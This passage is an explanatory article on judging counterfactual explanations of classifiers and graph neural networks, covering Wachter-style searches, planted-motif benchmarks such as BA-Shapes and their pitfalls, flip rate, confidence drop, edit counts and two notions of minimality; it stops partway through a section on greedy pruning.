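# Judging counterfactual explanations by plausibility and edit sparsity when no correct explanation is known

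## What a counterfactual explanation is, and why there is usually no correct one to compare it with

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input, or the change itself, that makes a model give a different prediction. The model is usually a classifier, which sorts inputs into classes, such as loan applications into approved and rejected or molecules into toxic and harmless. A classifier typically computes a probability for each class and outputs the most probable one. The computation may use thousands or billions of learned numbers, and a person learns very little by reading them. A counterfactual explanation instead lets the reader compare the original input with one that the classifier treats differently. An explainer is an algorithm that produces explanations for another model's predictions.

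Judging such an explanation is harder than producing it, because for most models nobody knows the correct explanation of a prediction. Some researchers score counterfactual explanations by whether the prediction flips, how few edits that takes and how realistic the edited input looks. Much of the argument over these criteria concerns graph neural networks, where the most common alternative is to plant a known pattern in artificial data and check whether the explainer finds it.

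### Searching for a close input with a different prediction

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations that an organisation could give to a person affected by an automated decision. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and explains that it would have made an offer if the applicant had earned £45,000. The general form contains the actual values of some variables, alternative values for them, and the score the model would have returned with those alternatives and everything else unchanged.

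A counterfactual explanation describes the model and need not be true of the world. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a man who finds a woman trustworthy because she is a Capricorn. The statement "If she were not a Capricorn, he would not trust her" may describe his belief accurately, whether or not star signs affect character.

Finding a counterfactual is an optimisation problem. Call the original input x, the candidate x′, the model's output for the candidate f(x′) and the desired output y′. The search looks for the x′ that makes this sum smallest:

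λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term is large when the model's output is far from the desired output y′. The term d is the distance between the candidate and the original. The number λ sets how much the squared term counts relative to the distance. The search raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′, while the model's weights stay fixed.

Wachter and colleagues suggest computing d by dividing the change in each feature by a measure of how much that feature usually varies in the data, then adding up the absolute values. Minimizing this sum tends to produce edit sparsity, meaning that few features change, which makes the result easier to communicate. Using squared changes instead tends to spread small changes over many features, because two changes of 1 add 2 to d while a single change of 2 adds 4.

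The choice of distance measure can determine which explanation a person receives. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for the change that would bring a student's predicted grade to the average. One student had a grade average of 3.7, an exam score of 48 and an above-average prediction. With plain squared distance and race restricted to the dataset's two values, the search returned a grade average of −1.6, which no student has, and an exam score of 45.9. When they rescaled each variable by its spread, the search returned 3.5 and 33.1 for the same student.

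So closeness is not enough. Much the same search on images produces adversarial examples (inputs changed slightly so that the model gives a wrong prediction). Wachter and colleagues concluded that whether a counterfactual comes from a "possible world" matters at least as much as how close it is. They also recommended giving people several counterfactuals, since the closest one may involve something the person cannot change.

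### Graphs and graph neural networks

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some pairs of them. In a friendship network, the nodes are people and the edges are friendships; in a molecule, they are atoms and bonds. Nodes often have features, such as a person's income. A node's degree is the number of edges it has. An edge edit adds or deletes one edge.

A graph neural network (GNN) makes predictions about nodes or whole graphs by passing information along edges in a series of layers. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) compares eight GNN designs. In one of the simplest, the graph convolutional network (GCN), each layer replaces a node's numbers with a weighted mean of its own and its neighbours' numbers, transformed by weights that the network learned in training. After one layer, a node's numbers depend on its direct neighbours,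 and after two layers they also depend on the neighbours' neighbours. A last step turns the numbers into class probabilities, either for each node or, after pooling all the nodes, for the whole graph. Adding or removing an edge can therefore flip a prediction by changing which information reaches a node.

*A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations* (Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2022) compares the definitions in use and requires only that the model's prediction on the edited graph differ from its prediction on the original. The two graphs don't have to resemble each other under this definition, but most methods search for a similar graph by minimising a sum of one term for the prediction and another for the similarity between the graphs, much as in the formula above. *ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) also imposes an edit budget, the largest number of edits an explainer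 may make, which is five by default. The ATEX-CF explainer can both add and delete edges.

Edges make the search harder because an edge is either present or absent, while a feature such as income can change by a small amount. A graph with 1,000 nodes has 499,500 pairs of nodes, and every pair is a possible edit. Many explainers consider only deletions, which keeps the list of candidates short.

Other GNN explainers return a factual explanation, which is the part of the existing graph that supports the prediction. Factual explanations are naturally suited to comparison with a known pattern, because an evaluator can check whether the explainer highlighted the right nodes or edges. A counterfactual may instead add an edge that was never in the graph.

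### Alice's loan

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a synthetic dataset of loan decisions, a graph of 1,000 nodes and 3,950 edges. The labels follow a rule that approval requires an income above 5 and more than 3 connections. An applicant, Alice, has an income of 6, which is high enough, but only 3 connections, which is one too few. The model predicts rejection.

An explainer that can only delete edges cannot find a counterfactual explanation for Alice, because losing connections takes her further below the threshold. Adding one edge gives her a fourth connection, which meets the threshold and flips the decision. The explanation is that she would have got the loan with one more connection.

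Under the same rule, an applicant with an income of 6 and 4 connections is approved but would be rejected if one connection were deleted, so a deletion-only explainer works well for that applicant. An applicant with an income of 4 is rejected regardless of their connections, so only a change to the income feature could produce a counterfactual.

Under the rule, any new connection would flip the decision for Alice. If she is one of the 1,000 applicants, she has 996 people left to connect to, and each link takes one edit, so we cannot rank the links by counting flips and edits. Zhang and colleagues distinguish them by realism. A link to a billionaire would succeed but is implausible, whereas a link to a peer is a step Alice might actually take.

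### Why the correct explanation is usually unknown

The written rule determines Alice's label, but a counterfactual explanation has to explain the prediction of a trained network. Training uses features, edges and labels to adjust the network's weights until its outputs match the labels. The network is never given the rule, and it may produce the same outputs on some other basis.

Suppose that well-connected applicants in the data also tend to have neighbours with high incomes. A GNN combines each node's features with its neighbours', so it could learn to approve people whose neighbours earn a lot and still be right most of the time. This network would reject Alice too. Adding a fourth connection, to someone with a modest income, might not change the decision, but a link to the billionaire would. "Alice has too few connections" would then correctly describe the lender's rule but not why the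 network rejected her.

A network can be highly accurate without computing the lender's rule, because two different rules can agree on nearly every case in a dataset. A flip that the rule forbids would show that the network is not computing it. An example would be a prediction that changes from rejection to approval when edges are added for an applicant with an income of 4.

A result from Zhang and colleagues hints at such differences. They trained three kinds of GNN on the loan data, with the same rule behind the labels, and ran PGExplainer on each, restricting it to deletions. It flipped 10% of the tested predictions for a GCN, 8% for a graph attention network and 39% for a graph transformer (the last two learn how much weight to give each neighbour). This is weak evidence about what the networks had learned, because part of the gap may reflect how well PGExplainer suits each design.

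When a dataset does not come from a written rule, even the cause of the label may be uncertain. Nobody has a formula for why a paper belongs to one research field and not another, or why a molecule is toxic. For text, people can underline the words that make a film review negative, and researchers can compare explanations with those words. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, points out that true explanations are even harder to collect for graphs because graphs are abstract. It adds that it is not always clear whether the model used the supposed ground truth at all. *Zorro* (2021), which introduces a GNN explainer, compares collecting the correct explanation to "asking the trained model what it was thinking about" and calls this impossible.

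A correct explanation is sometimes available. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications on evaluating explanations and sorts their measures into 41 groups, only two of which need a known correct explanation. One compares explanations with annotated or synthetic data. The other uses a transparent model, whose reasoning a person can read directly, so the model's own basis for its prediction is known, but people want explanations mainly for models that are not transparent. Comparison with annotated or synthetic data is nonetheless the most common proposal in the review, with 119 references against 12 for transparent models.

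Synthetic data can also have more than one defensible explanation. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) examined a benchmark that treats a planted five-node "house" as the correct explanation, and found that a square or a triangle also led the network to the correct prediction for several types of node. Longa and colleagues used a dataset in which a node's label depends on its distance from an infected node. When several short paths lead from infected nodes to the same node, each path is a valid explanation, so they compared the explainer's output with every valid path and kept the best score.

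### Two meanings of "plausibility", and faithfulness

Researchers use "plausibility" for two unrelated properties. In work on counterfactuals, it usually means how realistic the edited input is. A grade average of −1.6 is implausible in this sense, and so is an old paper that cites a newer one. Below, "plausibility" means realism unless otherwise noted.

In many GNN benchmarks, plausibility means agreement with the explanation that people expect. In Longa and colleagues' version, explainers give every node an importance score, and plausibility is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen node from the expected explanation scores higher than a randomly chosen node outside it. A value of 1 means that the explainer ranked all the expected nodes first, and random scores would give 0.5. Longa and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends completely on how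 one defines the expected explanation. They describe it as the concept an accurate GNN "is expected to have learned", which is an assumption about the network.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model relies on. It differs from both kinds of plausibility, as the imagined network that looks at neighbours' incomes shows. A link between Alice and a modestly paid peer is realistic and agrees with what anyone who knows the lender's rule would expect, but it does not flip the network's prediction. The link to the billionaire is unrealistic and suggests the wrong reason to someone who knows the rule, but it reveals that the network does rely on neighbours' incomes.

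Dembinsky and colleagues likewise warn that faithfulness and agreement with human expectations need not go together. When an explanation looks strange, a person cannot tell from its looks whether the explainer failed or the model has learned something strange. Discarding odd explanations would then hide the faults that an auditor most needs to find. (They call faithfulness "fidelity", a word that Zhang and colleagues use for the confidence drop, the fall in the probability of the original class after the edits. A high confidence drop shows that the edits moved the model's output, which is a narrower claim.)

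Zhang and colleagues evaluate their counterfactuals without treating any predefined pattern as the correct answer. They write that their evaluation "reflects the model's actual behavior and is based on plausibility and edit sparsity." Those two measures and the flip rate make three scores. The flip rate is the share of inputs whose prediction the explainer changes, the edit count is the number of features or edges it changes to do so, and plausibility is how realistic the edited input is. For Alice, plausibility is the only score that could favour the peer over the billionaire.

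## Scoring an explanation by its overlap with a planted motif

Many GNN benchmarks plant a known correct explanation in the data. Researchers attach copies of a small pattern, called a motif, to a random graph and let the motif determine the labels. They train a GNN on those labels, run an explainer on its predictions and check whether the explainer picks out the motif, which serves as the ground-truth explanation. Motif overlap is any measure of the extent to which an explanation's edges lie in the motif.

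### How BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles work

*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) introduced an explainer of the same name and the datasets that many later papers reuse. One of the datasets, BA-Shapes, starts with a random graph of 300 nodes built with the Barabási–Albert model, in which each new node tends to connect to nodes that already have many connections. Ying and colleagues attached 80 houses to random nodes of this graph. Each house has five nodes and six edges, arranged as a square with a triangular roof. They then added random edges across the whole graph as noise, one for every ten nodes.

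Each of the resulting 700 nodes has one of four labels: top of a house, middle (the two corners where the roof meets the walls), bottom, or not in a house. The nodes have no informative features, so the network has to predict the labels from the edges. The top node and the bottom nodes each have two edges within their house, so the network needs information from farther away to tell them apart. That makes the whole house a natural candidate for the explanation.

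In Tree-Cycles, the base graph is a binary tree with eight levels, and the motifs are 80 rings of six nodes. Nodes have only two labels, and the network predicts whether a node belongs to a ring. A harder variant, Tree-Grid, uses three-by-three grids instead of rings.

Once the network is trained, the researcher picks a node that the network classifies as part of a motif and runs the explainer. GNNExplainer gives every edge near that node a weight between 0 and 1. Without changing the network, it searches for weights that keep the probability of the predicted class high and their own sum small. The edges with the highest weights form the explanation, which the researcher compares with the edges of the motif.

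This produces a factual explanation. Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2022) used the same datasets for counterfactual explanations in *CF-GNNExplainer*. Their explainer looks for the smallest set of edges whose deletion changes the prediction, for instance from "top of a house" to "not in a house". They chose synthetic data because no real node-classification datasets had ground-truth explanations.

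### Turning overlap into a number

Ying and colleagues treat the comparison as a sorting task in which edges in the motif should receive high weights and all other edges low ones. The usual score is again the area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC), computed over edges instead of nodes.

ROC AUC can be high even when the explanation is useless. In BA-Shapes, the neighbourhood that a three-layer network uses for one node contains 1,106 edges on average, and only six of them belong to the node's house. Suppose an explainer ranks ten irrelevant edges first, then the six house edges, then everything else. A random house edge outranks a random other edge 99% of the time, so ROC AUC is 0.99, but none of the six highest-ranked edges belongs to the house.

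The area under the precision-recall curve is harsher. Precision is the share of selected edges that belong to the motif, and recall is the share of motif edges that the explainer selected. In the example just given, the precision-recall score would be about 0.25. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* computed both scores for GNNExplainer, along with its recall when the explanation contains six or 20 edges:

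| Node type | ROC AUC | Precision-recall AUC | Recall with 6 edges | Recall with 20 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of house | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Middle of house | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Bottom of house | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Ring (Tree-Cycles) | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.97 |

For the middle nodes, the ROC AUC is nearly perfect even though the explanation finds only about half the house. Choosing six edges also relies on knowing the motif's size, because a house and a ring both have exactly six. Ying and colleagues set the explanation's size to the motif's size on their synthetic datasets, but someone explaining a real prediction doesn't know what size to choose.

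Lucic and colleagues apply a stricter rule to counterfactuals, counting an explanation as correct only if every deleted edge lies inside the motif. Accuracy is the share of correct explanations among nodes that the network predicts are in a motif. By this measure, CF-GNNExplainer scored 94% on Tree-Cycles and 96% on both Tree-Grid and BA-Shapes. The explainer does not have to find the whole motif, so deleting one edge of a house motif is enough if the prediction flips.

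The same explainer can do well under one score and badly under the other. Lucic and colleagues turned GNNExplainer into a counterfactual method by deleting the edges it ranked highest. On BA-Shapes, its accuracy was 52% when they deleted one edge and 24% when they deleted six, compared with the ROC AUC of 0.93 to 0.98 in the table. The comparison is rough because each paper trained its own networks, but one stray edge among six fails the stricter rule while barely changing ROC AUC.

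Simple baselines also do better than one might expect. Lucic and colleagues repeatedly deleted random edges and kept the smallest set that flipped the prediction. This reached 77% accuracy on Tree-Grid, though only 17% on BA-Shapes. Another baseline deletes every edge of the node in question. On BA-Shapes it scored 99%, higher than CF-GNNExplainer. Most edges of a house node belong to the house, so this method passes the test without any search for the edges that matter. (On the two tree datasets it found no counterfactuals for motif nodes, so it has no accuracy there.)

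### Added edges have no score

Scoring by overlap with the planted motif works for deleted edges because each one was either part of the motif or not. An added edge was never in the original graph, so it cannot overlap with the motif.

In the BA2Motif dataset, some graphs contain a house and the others contain a ring of five nodes, and the network has to tell the two kinds apart. A house is a five-node ring with one more edge, the beam under the roof. Deleting the beam turns a house into a ring, and the rule would count this as correct. Adding the beam to a ring turns it into a house, which is just as informative, but the rule either marks this edit wrong or leaves it without a score.

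An evaluator could extend the rule to accept new edges between two nodes of the same motif, such as the beam. This extension would not help with a node outside every motif. A counterfactual for such a node might build part of a house around it, and there are many places to build one. Lucic and colleagues leave these nodes out of their accuracy score because the nodes have no ground-truth explanation.

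### Five pitfalls

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, identified five ways that comparing an explanation with a planted motif can mislead. Chaszczewicz (2023) restates them in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, a review of explanation methods. Four concern a mismatch between the motif and what the trained network relies on. The fifth is the trivial explanation, where the motif is too easy to find.

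A bias term is a constant that a network adds to a class's score whatever the input. Suppose a network gives "ring" a constant score of 1 and gives "house" a score of 3 if it detects a house and 0 otherwise. It classifies every BA2Motif graph correctly without detecting rings. An explainer that highlights the ring gets a perfect score for motif overlap, even though deleting the ring would not change either class's score.

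Longa and colleagues found signs of this behaviour, which they call laziness, when they tested twelve explainers on six datasets. Besides motif overlap, they measured how well the highlighted part alone preserved the network's output and, for whole graphs, how far the output fell without that part. In one dataset, graphs of one class contain both a grid and a house, and graphs of the other class contain only one of them. For graphs with both, motif overlap and the output-based scores rose together. For graphs with only one, explanations with high overlap mostly had poor output-based scores, and vice versa. The networks had apparently learned to detect the combination and to output the other class by default.

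The design of that dataset may not be the only cause, even though "both" is easier to define by presence than "only one". Longa and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a dataset where the classes differ only in whether one house is all blue or all green. No network had explanations that scored well for both colours. Some networks seemed to have learned blue and others green, so the default can depend on the network even when the data favour neither class.

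A network may need only part of the planted motif. Longa and colleagues trained networks to detect a three-by-three grid attached to a random graph that contains no squares, so one square is enough to identify the class. The grid has 12 edges and a square has four, so an explainer that correctly returned the one square a network used would recover only a third of the edges counted as the correct explanation.

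The BA-Shapes house has the same weakness, since its triangle or square can suffice. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* also gave the network only part of the graph and measured its remaining uncertainty as entropy, which is lower when the network is more certain. For middle nodes, entropy was 0.96 with the house and 0.93 with the full neighbourhood. The difference is small, but if the house were the best explanation, its entropy should have been clearly lower. It was clearly lower for bottom nodes, at 0.95 with the house and 1.16 with the full neighbourhood.

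**Trivial explanations.** An explainer may find the motif without using the network at all. Personalized PageRank, for example, simulates a random walk that starts at the node being explained, follows random edges and repeatedly returns to the start. It gives high scores to the nodes and edges that the walk visits often. If the walk starts inside a house motif, it will spend a lot of time there, whatever the network has learned.

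In *GraphFramEx*, Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022) compared PageRank with other explainers on the synthetic datasets from *GNNExplainer*, and PageRank had the highest motif overlap. Saliency, which measures how sensitive the network's output is to each node's features, had one of the lowest overlaps on every synthetic dataset. But on ten real datasets, including citation networks and Wikipedia pages, Saliency came first overall and PageRank did not do well.

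The real datasets have no planted motifs, so Amara and colleagues ranked the explainers there by a score based on predictions. Let N be the share of predictions that change when one removes the explanation, and S the share that stay the same when one keeps only the explanation. With equal weights, their characterization score is

2 · N · S / (N + S)

The characterization score is low whenever either share is low. For example, if S is 1 but N is 0.2, the score is only 0.33. The datasets themselves, and not just the change of score, must account for much of the reversal in ranking, because PageRank also had the best characterization score on the synthetic data. Amara and colleagues point out that node features are meaningful in the real data, which helps a method that works through features.

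If a network never learned to detect rings, an accurate explanation of its predictions will not contain a ring, so the explainer will get a low overlap score despite being right. Lucic and colleagues report test accuracy of at least 87% for their networks, so a fair number of nodes could have been misclassified or classified correctly for the wrong reason. Longa and colleagues discarded every network below 95% accuracy on its training data. Two of their eight designs, GraphSAGE and the graph attention network, never reached that level on three of the four graph-classification datasets.

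Some architectures make the network use edges outside the motif. In a GCN, the weight of each neighbour depends on how many edges the two nodes have. An edge connecting a house motif to the base graph therefore changes the values computed for nodes in the house, even though it doesn't affect the label. Assigning some importance to this edge describes the network correctly but lowers the explainer's overlap score.

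Longa and colleagues found large differences between designs. In graph classification, the GCN was on average the easiest to explain and the graph isomorphism network (GIN) the hardest. They could not fully account for this gap, since the two designs are about equally simple. They suggest that explainers may be tuned to GCNs because researchers developed and tested most of them on that design.

### Two perfect networks with different explanations

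*XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks* (Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda, 2024) gives the clearest demonstration I know of that a benchmark can have a second, unnoticed answer.

They trained three kinds of network on four synthetic datasets, and the best network of each kind classified every graph correctly. Two of them, GIN and GraphConv, learn the weights they use to pass information along edges. The third, the graph echo state network, keeps those weights at their random starting values.

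In three of the four datasets, a graph's average degree is enough to determine its class. In BA2Motif, the simplest case, a house has one more edge than a five-node ring, so the average degree is 2.08 in every graph with a house and exactly 2 in every graph with a ring. A network can classify all the BA2Motif graphs correctly by computing something close to an edge count.

Fontanesi and colleagues therefore defined a second ground-truth explanation, the nodes with more than three edges, which push the average up. They scored the explainers against both. With CAM, an explainer that computes how much each node contributes to the output, the echo state network's explanations on BA2Motif had a ROC AUC of 0.77 for the motif and 1.0 for the high-degree nodes. On a grid-detection dataset, GraphConv's explanations scored 1.0 for the grid and 0.73 for the high-degree nodes.

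So two networks with perfect accuracy on the same data can need different explanations. CAM probably described the echo state network correctly, but an evaluator who knew only about the grid would have scored CAM's explanations 0.81 on that network and 1.0 on GraphConv, and might have concluded that CAM works badly on echo state networks. This argument depends on trusting CAM, and some results are less clear. On BA2Motif, GraphConv's explanations scored 0.84 for the motif and 0.97 for the high-degree nodes, so it is hard to tell which of the two the network used.

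### The case for better benchmarks

Despite the title of their paper, Faber and colleagues recommend keeping ground-truth explanations and choosing the data more carefully. As Chaszczewicz explains, they distrust the main alternative, which is to edit the graph and watch the prediction. Suppose a class requires motif A or motif B, and a graph contains both. Deleting either one leaves the prediction unchanged, so both would look unimportant. Edited graphs may also differ from anything in the training data. (A later section takes up how far their own pitfalls apply to scores based on predictions.)

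The code for their paper contains three experiments, named infection, community and saturation. The infection data are the original version of the infected-node dataset that Longa and colleagues used. The graph has 1,000 nodes, 50 of them infected at random. Distances follow the direction of the edges, and all distances of four or more share one class. The ground-truth explanation for a node at distance two is a two-edge path to it from an infected node.

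This design deals with several of the pitfalls. If there is only one such path, every edge on it is necessary, so no smaller pattern inside the explanation would be enough. Highlighting the whole neighbourhood also fails, because a node has about four incoming edges on average, so roughly 20 nodes lie within two steps of it, and only two of them are on the path.

The default class is harder to remove. A node far from any infection has its label because no short path connects it to an infected node, and an explainer can't highlight a missing path. Longa and colleagues used a version with three classes. For distant nodes, they defined the explanation as every path the network would have to check. Explanations for this class scored poorly for every design except the GCN, whose explanations scored poorly on the other two classes.

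According to Chaszczewicz, no explainer did well on all three of Faber and colleagues' datasets. This counts in the datasets' favour, since a test on which PageRank can score best is a weak one. Amara and colleagues report that results on these datasets, unlike most results on the older ones, were consistent with results on real data, and they encourage others to use the newer datasets.

Chaszczewicz reports results from a later generator of synthetic graphs that follows the same recommendations. An explainer called SubgraphX did best on the generated graphs, but gradient-based methods, which include Saliency, did best on three real datasets. Avoiding the known pitfalls may be necessary for a useful ranking of explainers, but it doesn't seem to be enough.

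Explanations can also be tested on real molecules instead of artificial graphs, because chemists sometimes know which part of a molecule matters. Ying and colleagues ran GNNExplainer on MUTAG, a set of 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. In the examples they show, it highlighted carbon rings and the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂, which are known to cause mutations. However, knowing what causes mutations doesn't establish what a network uses to predict them, which could be some other feature that tends to occur in the same molecules.

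Motif overlap can also help distinguish informative counterfactuals from adversarial examples. Flip rates and edit counts cannot, because an adversarial example can also flip the prediction with a small edit. Lucic and colleagues cite their high accuracy on this measure as confirming that their counterfactuals are informative and not adversarial. This is reasonable if the network relies on the motif, but if it relies on something else, an edit that exposes the real basis of the prediction would fall outside the motif and look adversarial.

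Longa and colleagues suggest using motif overlap more cautiously, to test the benchmark's assumption that the network has learned the planted motif. If an explanation has high overlap but does badly on the network's own output, or the reverse, the network has probably learned something else. A low overlap score therefore does not automatically count against the explainer.

### What the motif cannot establish about a trained network

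A network may not rely on the planted motif, even when the dataset is carefully built. Longa and colleagues tested this on a dataset where the task is to count star-shaped motifs. Each graph has a random part with one to four stars attached, and the three classes are one star, two stars, and three or four stars. The networks they kept reached about 99% accuracy.

They then gave every network only the ground-truth explanation, the stars without the random part. All the networks answered "three or four stars" every time, even for a single star. Clearly, these networks did not recognise the first two classes from the stars alone. A graph without a random part is unlike anything in the training data, which may explain some of the failure. But that would not justify the benchmark's treatment of the stars as the complete explanation.

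A good score on a benchmark is also weak evidence of how the explainer will do on another network. Amara and colleagues used their results on real datasets to build a decision tree that recommends an explainer for each purpose. They then tested the explainers on a graph of eBay transactions with 289,000 nodes, asking each to explain why the network had flagged certain transactions as fraudulent. GNNExplainer did best by a wide margin, although, as Chaszczewicz notes, the decision tree would not have recommended it for any purpose.

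*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* proposes choosing the ground-truth explanation after training. The evaluator tries several candidate motifs around a node, runs the network on each one alone, and selects the one that gives the correct prediction with the least uncertainty. This bases the ground truth on the network being explained, which is better than assuming that the house must be right. However, the choice now depends on how the network responds to edited graphs, which is the kind of evidence that planted motifs were supposed to replace. The search is also limited to the candidates the evaluator includes, so on BA2Motif a search through triangles, squares and houses would have missed the average degree.

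## Measuring whether the prediction flips and how many edits it takes

An evaluator can check for a flip without knowing the correct explanation, by running the model on the edited input and comparing the new prediction with the old one. If adding one connection changes the prediction for Alice from rejection to approval, the prediction has flipped, whatever the network has learned. The check also works for added edges, which motif overlap cannot score.

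Flips are easy to get, though, because changing enough of the input will change almost any prediction. Evaluators therefore also count the edits.

### Flip rate and confidence drop

Suppose an evaluator tests an explainer on N inputs. For each input xᵢ, the explainer returns an edited version x′ᵢ, and f gives the model's predicted class. Then

flip rate = (1/N) · Σ 1[f(x′ᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ)]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An input for which the explainer finds nothing counts as 0. Some papers also require a particular new class. In BA-Shapes, a change from "top of a house" to "middle of a house" is a flip by this formula, but it would fail if the evaluator had asked for "not in a house".

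The confidence drop for one input is

p(c | x) − p(c | x′)

where c is the class the model originally predicted and p is the probability it gives to that class. Papers report the average over inputs. With two classes, an edit that takes the probability from 0.95 to 0.55 has a drop of 0.40 but no flip, while an edit that takes it from 0.52 to 0.48 flips the prediction with a drop of only 0.04.

The two scores also differ in practice. Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*, tested CF-GNNExplainer on Cora, a network of 2,708 research papers linked by citations. The explainer flipped every prediction but lowered confidence by only 0.14 on average.

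Papers often call one of these scores "fidelity", but they differ on whether a high or low value is better. Lucic and colleagues define fidelity as the share of predictions that stay the same after the edits, so lower is better. Their score of 0.39 for CF-GNNExplainer on BA-Shapes therefore means that 61% of predictions flipped. Bajaj, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks*, use the word for the drop in confidence, so higher is better. Villia and colleagues do the same.

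The flip rate depends on how extensively the explainer searches, so a failure to flip doesn't prove that no counterfactual exists. *Counterfactual Training* (2026), which proposes a way to train models so that their counterfactuals are more realistic, limited the search to 50 steps of a fixed size. It notes that more or larger steps would raise the flip rate.

Flip rates for the same explainer can also differ a lot between papers. Lucic and colleagues report that CF-GNNExplainer flips 61% of predictions on BA-Shapes and 79% on Tree-Cycles, while Villia and colleagues report 100% and 39%. Each group trained its own networks, so a flip rate from one paper is a poor baseline for another.

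The random baseline of Lucic and colleagues shows why the flip rate should be reported with the number of edits. It flipped the prediction for every node on all three of their datasets, while CF-GNNExplainer failed to flip 39% of the predictions on BA-Shapes. But on BA-Shapes the random baseline deleted 503 edges on average, too many for anyone to learn much from, while CF-GNNExplainer deleted 2.39.

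### Counting edits, and how counting differs from distance

In a table, the edit count is the number of features whose value changed. In a graph, it is the number of edges added plus the number removed. If E is the original set of edges and E′ the edited set,

edit count = |E′ \ E| + |E \ E′|

where E′ \ E contains the edges that are in E′ but not in E. In text, the edit count is the smallest number of words that one must insert, delete or replace to turn the original into the edited version. Changing "a dull film" to "a gripping film" is one edit.

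Many papers turn the count into a share, and here too they differ on whether higher values are better. Bajaj and colleagues define sparsity as 1 − |S|/|E|, where S is the set of deleted edges, so higher values are better. *FlowCF* (Panagiotou and Ntoutsi, 2026) uses "sparsity" for the share of features that changed, which should be low.

Sparsity measured as a share of edges can also be misleading about the number of edits. CF-GNNExplainer deleted slightly more edges on average on BA-Shapes than on Tree-Cycles (2.39 against 2.09), but its sparsity was better on BA-Shapes (0.99 against 0.90) because the neighbourhoods there contain far more edges.

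Distance measures how far features move, and it can rank two counterfactuals in the opposite order from the edit count. Suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant with an income of £30,000 and savings of £5,000, but would approve either of the edited versions below. In the data, the standard deviation is £10,000 for income and £5,000 for savings. The distance is the sum of the changes, each divided by that feature's standard deviation.

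| | Income | Savings | Edit count | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | £30,000 | £5,000 | – | – |
| Version A | £50,000 | £5,000 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Version B | £35,000 | £7,500 | 2 | 1.0 |

Version A has fewer edits, but version B is closer to the original. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi found the same pattern on Adult, a dataset of census records with four numerical features. The explainer DiCE changed 77% of the numerical features and moved them by 2.64 standard deviations on average, while the explainer CCHVAE changed all of them but moved them by only 0.69.

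The two measures usually agree for edges, because an edge is either present or absent. Lucic and colleagues use the number of deleted edges as their distance.

Edit counts are hard to minimise by following gradients, that is, by repeatedly making small changes in whichever direction helps most. The count jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a feature changes at all, so it has no slope to follow. Explainers that search this way usually minimise the total amount of change instead, and often end up changing every feature slightly.

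Panagiotou and Ntoutsi compared six existing explainers on six datasets, and on average each one changed between 89% and 100% of the numerical features. The original method of Wachter and colleagues changed all of them, even though its distance is supposed to favour few changes. FlowCF adds a network that selects which features may change and freezes the rest. It changed 29% of the numerical features, but it flipped fewer predictions than DiCE (94% versus 100%).

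### Two meanings of "minimal"

A counterfactual is minimal in one sense if no edit can be dropped without undoing the flip, and in a different sense if no smaller set of edits would flip the prediction.

Suppose a model approves applicants who have a guarantor, and also those who have both a high income and a long work history. An applicant has none of these. There are three possible edits: edit a raises the income, edit b lengthens the work history, and edit c adds a guarantor. The set {a, b} flips the prediction, and dropping either edit brings back the rejection. But {c} flips the prediction with a single edit. So {a, b} is minimal in the sense that neither edit can be dropped, but not in the sense of using the fewest edits.

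*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) defines both properties formally. Let E be a set of new feature values that flips the prediction.

- E is minimal by inclusion if no other set of new values flips the prediction while changing only some of the features that E changes.
- E is minimal by size if no other set of new values, on any features, flips the prediction with fewer changes.

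Any set that is minimal by size is also minimal by inclusion, but the reverse is false, since {a, b} is minimal by inclusion but not by size. Amgoud and Cooper define closeness separately, as having the smallest distance from the original input among all inputs with a different prediction.

Their version of the first property is stricter than checking whether an edit can be dropped, because it also lets the remaining edited features take other values. In their running example, a classifier recommends an outing from the weather and a friend's favourite activity. For freezing weather and a friend who likes reading, it recommends the cinema. Changing the weather to mild and the activity to climbing changes the recommendation to the mountains. Undoing either edit brings back the cinema, so this explanation passes the simpler check. It fails the stricter one because changing only the weather,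 to hot, changes the recommendation to the beach. The two checks give the same result for edges, which have only two possible values.

Showing that an explanation is minimal by size is much harder. For a BA-Shapes node with 1,106 edges in its neighbourhood and an explanation that deletes three, proving that no smaller set of deletions would work may require testing 1,106 single edges and 611,065 pairs. Allowing additions would add more candidates. Amgoud and Cooper prove that the check is co-NP-complete for classifiers written as logical formulas over yes-or-no features, so no known algorithm is fast on every such formula.

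### Greedy pruning and the minimality ratio

Greedy pruning removes redundant edits with little computation. It starts with a set of edits that flips the prediction, undoes one of them and runs the model again. If the prediction is still flipped, it leaves that edit out; otherwise it restores it. It continues until a full pass through the remaining edits removes nothing.

Pruning never loses the flip or raises the edit count. At the end, no single edit can be dropped without losing the flip. But the result can depend on the order in which edits are tried. In the guarantor example, suppose an explainer starts with {a, b, c}. If it tries c first, it removes the guarantor and ends with {a, b}. If it tries a first, it can remove a and then b, which leaves {c}.

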